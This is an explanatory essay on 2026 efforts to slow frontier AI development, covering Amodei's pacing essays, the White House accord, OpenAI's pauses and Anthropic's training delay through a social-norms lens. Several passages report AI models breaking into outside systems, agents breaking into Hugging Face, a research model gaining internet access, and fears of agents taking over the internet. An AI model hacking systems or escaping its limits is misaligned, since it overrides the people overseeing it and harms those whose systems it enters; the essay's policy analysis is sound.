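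The designation also changes what the next company can expect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a threat itself. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the government has lowered b, the payoff to a company that is careful while its rivals are not. In the earlier example, where a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rivals are more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a government penalty cuts b to −2, that threshold rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline, so a supplier would have trouble being that sure of its rivals.

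## What followed when AI chiefs called for slower development in 2026?

In February 2026, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of Anthropic's deadline. On 12 September, the heads of both companies said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, and the heads of two rival companies backed them the same day.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." According to Berkowitz, Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. Staff at several AI companies had been asking since July for a way to slow down, and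 the midterm elections were 52 days away.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, not stopping training. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. They can from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

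### Who has to slow down first?

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as government supervisors sometimes do at banks.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

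Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down, and Anthropic can't take either alone. Amodei was therefore offering to slow down if others did too, which is the kind of conditional preference Bicchieri's definition requires. Shlomit Wagman had explained the reasoning behind such offers in Fortune that May (2026), arguing that a company that slows down while a rival doesn't "has simply lost ground", without making the world any safer.

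Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea without stating terms. Musk did not say in his post how many rivals would have to slow down, or by how much, before xAI did too. The posts probably changed normative expectations, since each company now knew that the others' leaders thought the industry ought to go slower, but they gave companies little reason to believe that any rival had slowed down. If every company is like company A in the earlier example, which follows a rule only if it sees three rivals following it, none will slow down first, even if they all want to.

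### The White House accord

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days later that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

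Duball describes a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agree to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They will give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders will assess the companies' controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on how well those controls work.

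Five of the six companies had already made promises about outside testing to the White House in 2023 or 2024. xAI had not, so the accord brought in the company with the weakest record among the large American developers. The promise about oversight staff was also timely, because the *New York Times* reported that same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

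The accord did not adopt the call for slower development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It had no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

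The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", but so vaguely that the people involved read it differently. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

### Who would write the common standards?

Companies can't follow common standards until someone writes them and decides who has met them. An industry body could do this, as INPO does for nuclear utilities. Its inspectors would understand the technology and could compare companies' safeguards, and companies would find it harder to dismiss criticism from their peers. However, the experts surveyed in 2023 were unenthusiastic about AI labs scrutinising each other, and INPO had the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

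In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the industry's proposals share the aim of freeing AI companies from ordinary law. She lists requests for a "bespoke regulator" that deals only with AI, immunity from laws against collusion, and federal rules that override state ones. A specialist regulator could be expert and still be too close to the few companies it oversees.

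Her objection is strongest against a body that replaces state law. California can already fine a company that breaks its own safety framework. A standards body that added inspections to state enforcement would strengthen oversight, but one that came with an exemption from state law could weaken it, however good its inspectors were.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had stopped some work before Amodei's essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

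OpenAI lost research time to these pauses in a close race, and it has since changed its practices. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use. But the pauses do not show that OpenAI was following a norm of slower development. It had urgent reasons of its own to stop, including the chance of another break-in, and would probably have done so even if no rival had mentioned pacing.

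OpenAI's September pause did little to slow its sales. On 29 September, while the pause was still in effect, the company signed the accord and launched a large set of products, including a personal assistant.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

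In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Nine months later, it alone delayed a model, by six weeks. In this respect it acted more cautiously than its written policy required, which is the reverse of decoupling, though such a short delay is limited evidence of how long it would hold back.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks.

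A simple example, which is not the group's model, shows how a delay can shrink so much. Suppose Anthropic would build the first dangerously capable model on day 300 and its closest rival would build one on day 303. If only Anthropic loses 42 days, the first such model arrives on day 303, a delay of three days. If both companies lose 42 days, the delay is 14 times as long and the model arrives on day 342, unless a third company builds one sooner.

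This is a good argument for coordination, and it partly supports Anthropic's case in February that pausing alone achieves little. But the estimate leaves out the chance that the extra work makes Anthropic's next model safer, and the chance that the delay persuades a rival to delay its own model.

The essay also proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The two waits don't cover exactly the same models, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

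### What the acts cost and who can check them

| Act | Cost to the company | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing slower development | Almost none | Only the words |
| Signing the White House accord | Little so far | Whether it names its auditors and publishes what they find |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Up to two weeks of some training each time | Very little beyond OpenAI's own account |
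| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Roughly, from when the model appears |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' research use of each new model | Nothing, without someone inside |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Sales of any finished model | Whether a new model is on sale |

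Stopping releases may be the most expensive of these, because Anthropic could have a finished model that it isn't selling while rivals sell theirs. The cost depends on how long the filters take to improve, and a company that wasn't ready to launch anything would lose nothing by announcing such a pause. Stopping releases is also the easiest of these to check.

The training delay is hard to verify because outsiders don't know when Anthropic originally meant to start, and a shortage of chips or an unfinished data centre could also push a training run into January. The embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have begun work, could settle this if they are allowed to see the company's earlier plans and publish what they find.

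### How much time does the lead over China allow?

Sacks and other prominent Silicon Valley figures argued on 12 September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, and that the Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed down further.

If the American lead over China is eight months, American companies could take eight months longer in total before they had to return to full speed or fall behind. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so he would then need either a longer lead or China's cooperation. He wants to keep American export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, partly because a longer lead leaves more time to be careful.

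Cooperation between the US and China looks difficult. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had refused such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't show how fast either country was developing AI.

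The objection is stronger against a two-year slowdown than against anything the companies have done so far. Even if every American company joined in, a six-week delay would shorten an eight-month lead by only about a sixth.

### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

Anthropic's delay partly meets Sacks's September dare to slow down without waiting for the government or be suspected of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks was not persuaded, and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" as well, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

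In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

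A leading company's support for a slowdown that binds everyone is weak evidence that it is giving anything up. Delaying alone is better evidence, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Who bears the burden also depends on what the law requires. Large companies can more easily afford compulsory audits, but a 60-day wait before using a much stronger model would mainly affect companies that have one. Amodei's proposal contains both, and legislators could keep the wait while making audits cheaper for small companies.

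Antitrust law raises the same suspicion. It is harsh on agreements between competitors to produce less or release later, because customers usually lose. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington leads.

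Without an exemption, each company can still publish its own tests, admit evaluators and announce its own delays, and its rivals can decide separately whether to follow. An agreement on release dates is much riskier, but it would give a company the most confidence that it wasn't slowing down alone. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would solve this problem, because the companies would be obeying a government and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

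### Is self-regulation enough?

Several writers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, say the AI accord is not enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that chooses what its auditor examines can pass an honest audit without having its most dangerous work checked. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* had earlier called for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards, warning that some companies would otherwise cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, add that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI.

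Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The history of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, supports her view, although that code did not originally require outside checks and the AI leaders' accord does call for them.

Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One point in his favour is that a voluntary standard is easier to update than a statute. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said technological change had already "rendered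 obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI. Trump also opposed a federal law, so the realistic alternative in September may have been no federal action.

The accord's critics could answer that it made inaction easier, because Trump could now point to a signed promise. But if the companies let auditors choose what to examine and publish the results, the accord will produce evidence that legislators and courts can use. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that has promised to stop its models from hacking may find it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

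### What would a norm of pacing look like?

A norm needs a rule clear enough that people can tell when someone breaks it. "Pace the frontier" isn't one yet, because the four chiefs have not agreed on how slow development should be. A fixed wait before a new model helps to build its successor would be such a rule if evaluators could confirm that companies kept to it. Anthropic's 14-day wait could become one if other companies adopted it.

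The best evidence that a shared norm is influencing AI companies would be a rival that has had no recent accident, delays a model it could profitably train, and says it is doing so because others have. It would not be evidence of a norm if companies slowed down only after their own models escaped, or if they all slowed down at once because chips were scarce or a law required it.

Companies that refuse to slow down should also face consequences. Amodei describes one way this might happen. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the other companies. His claim would be easy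 to test by asking people who turned down offers what they told the company and checking whether its policy changed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues when he says that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Better evidence on whether other companies will follow may come soon. Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run in January 2027. If no rival has matched the delay by then, Anthropic's next decision will show whether its restraint depended on others joining. Another long delay without its rivals would suggest conviction, as with company C in the earlier example. If Anthropic instead returns to full speed and gives its rivals' pace as the reason, it will have been a conditional follower of a norm that the others had not yet adopted.
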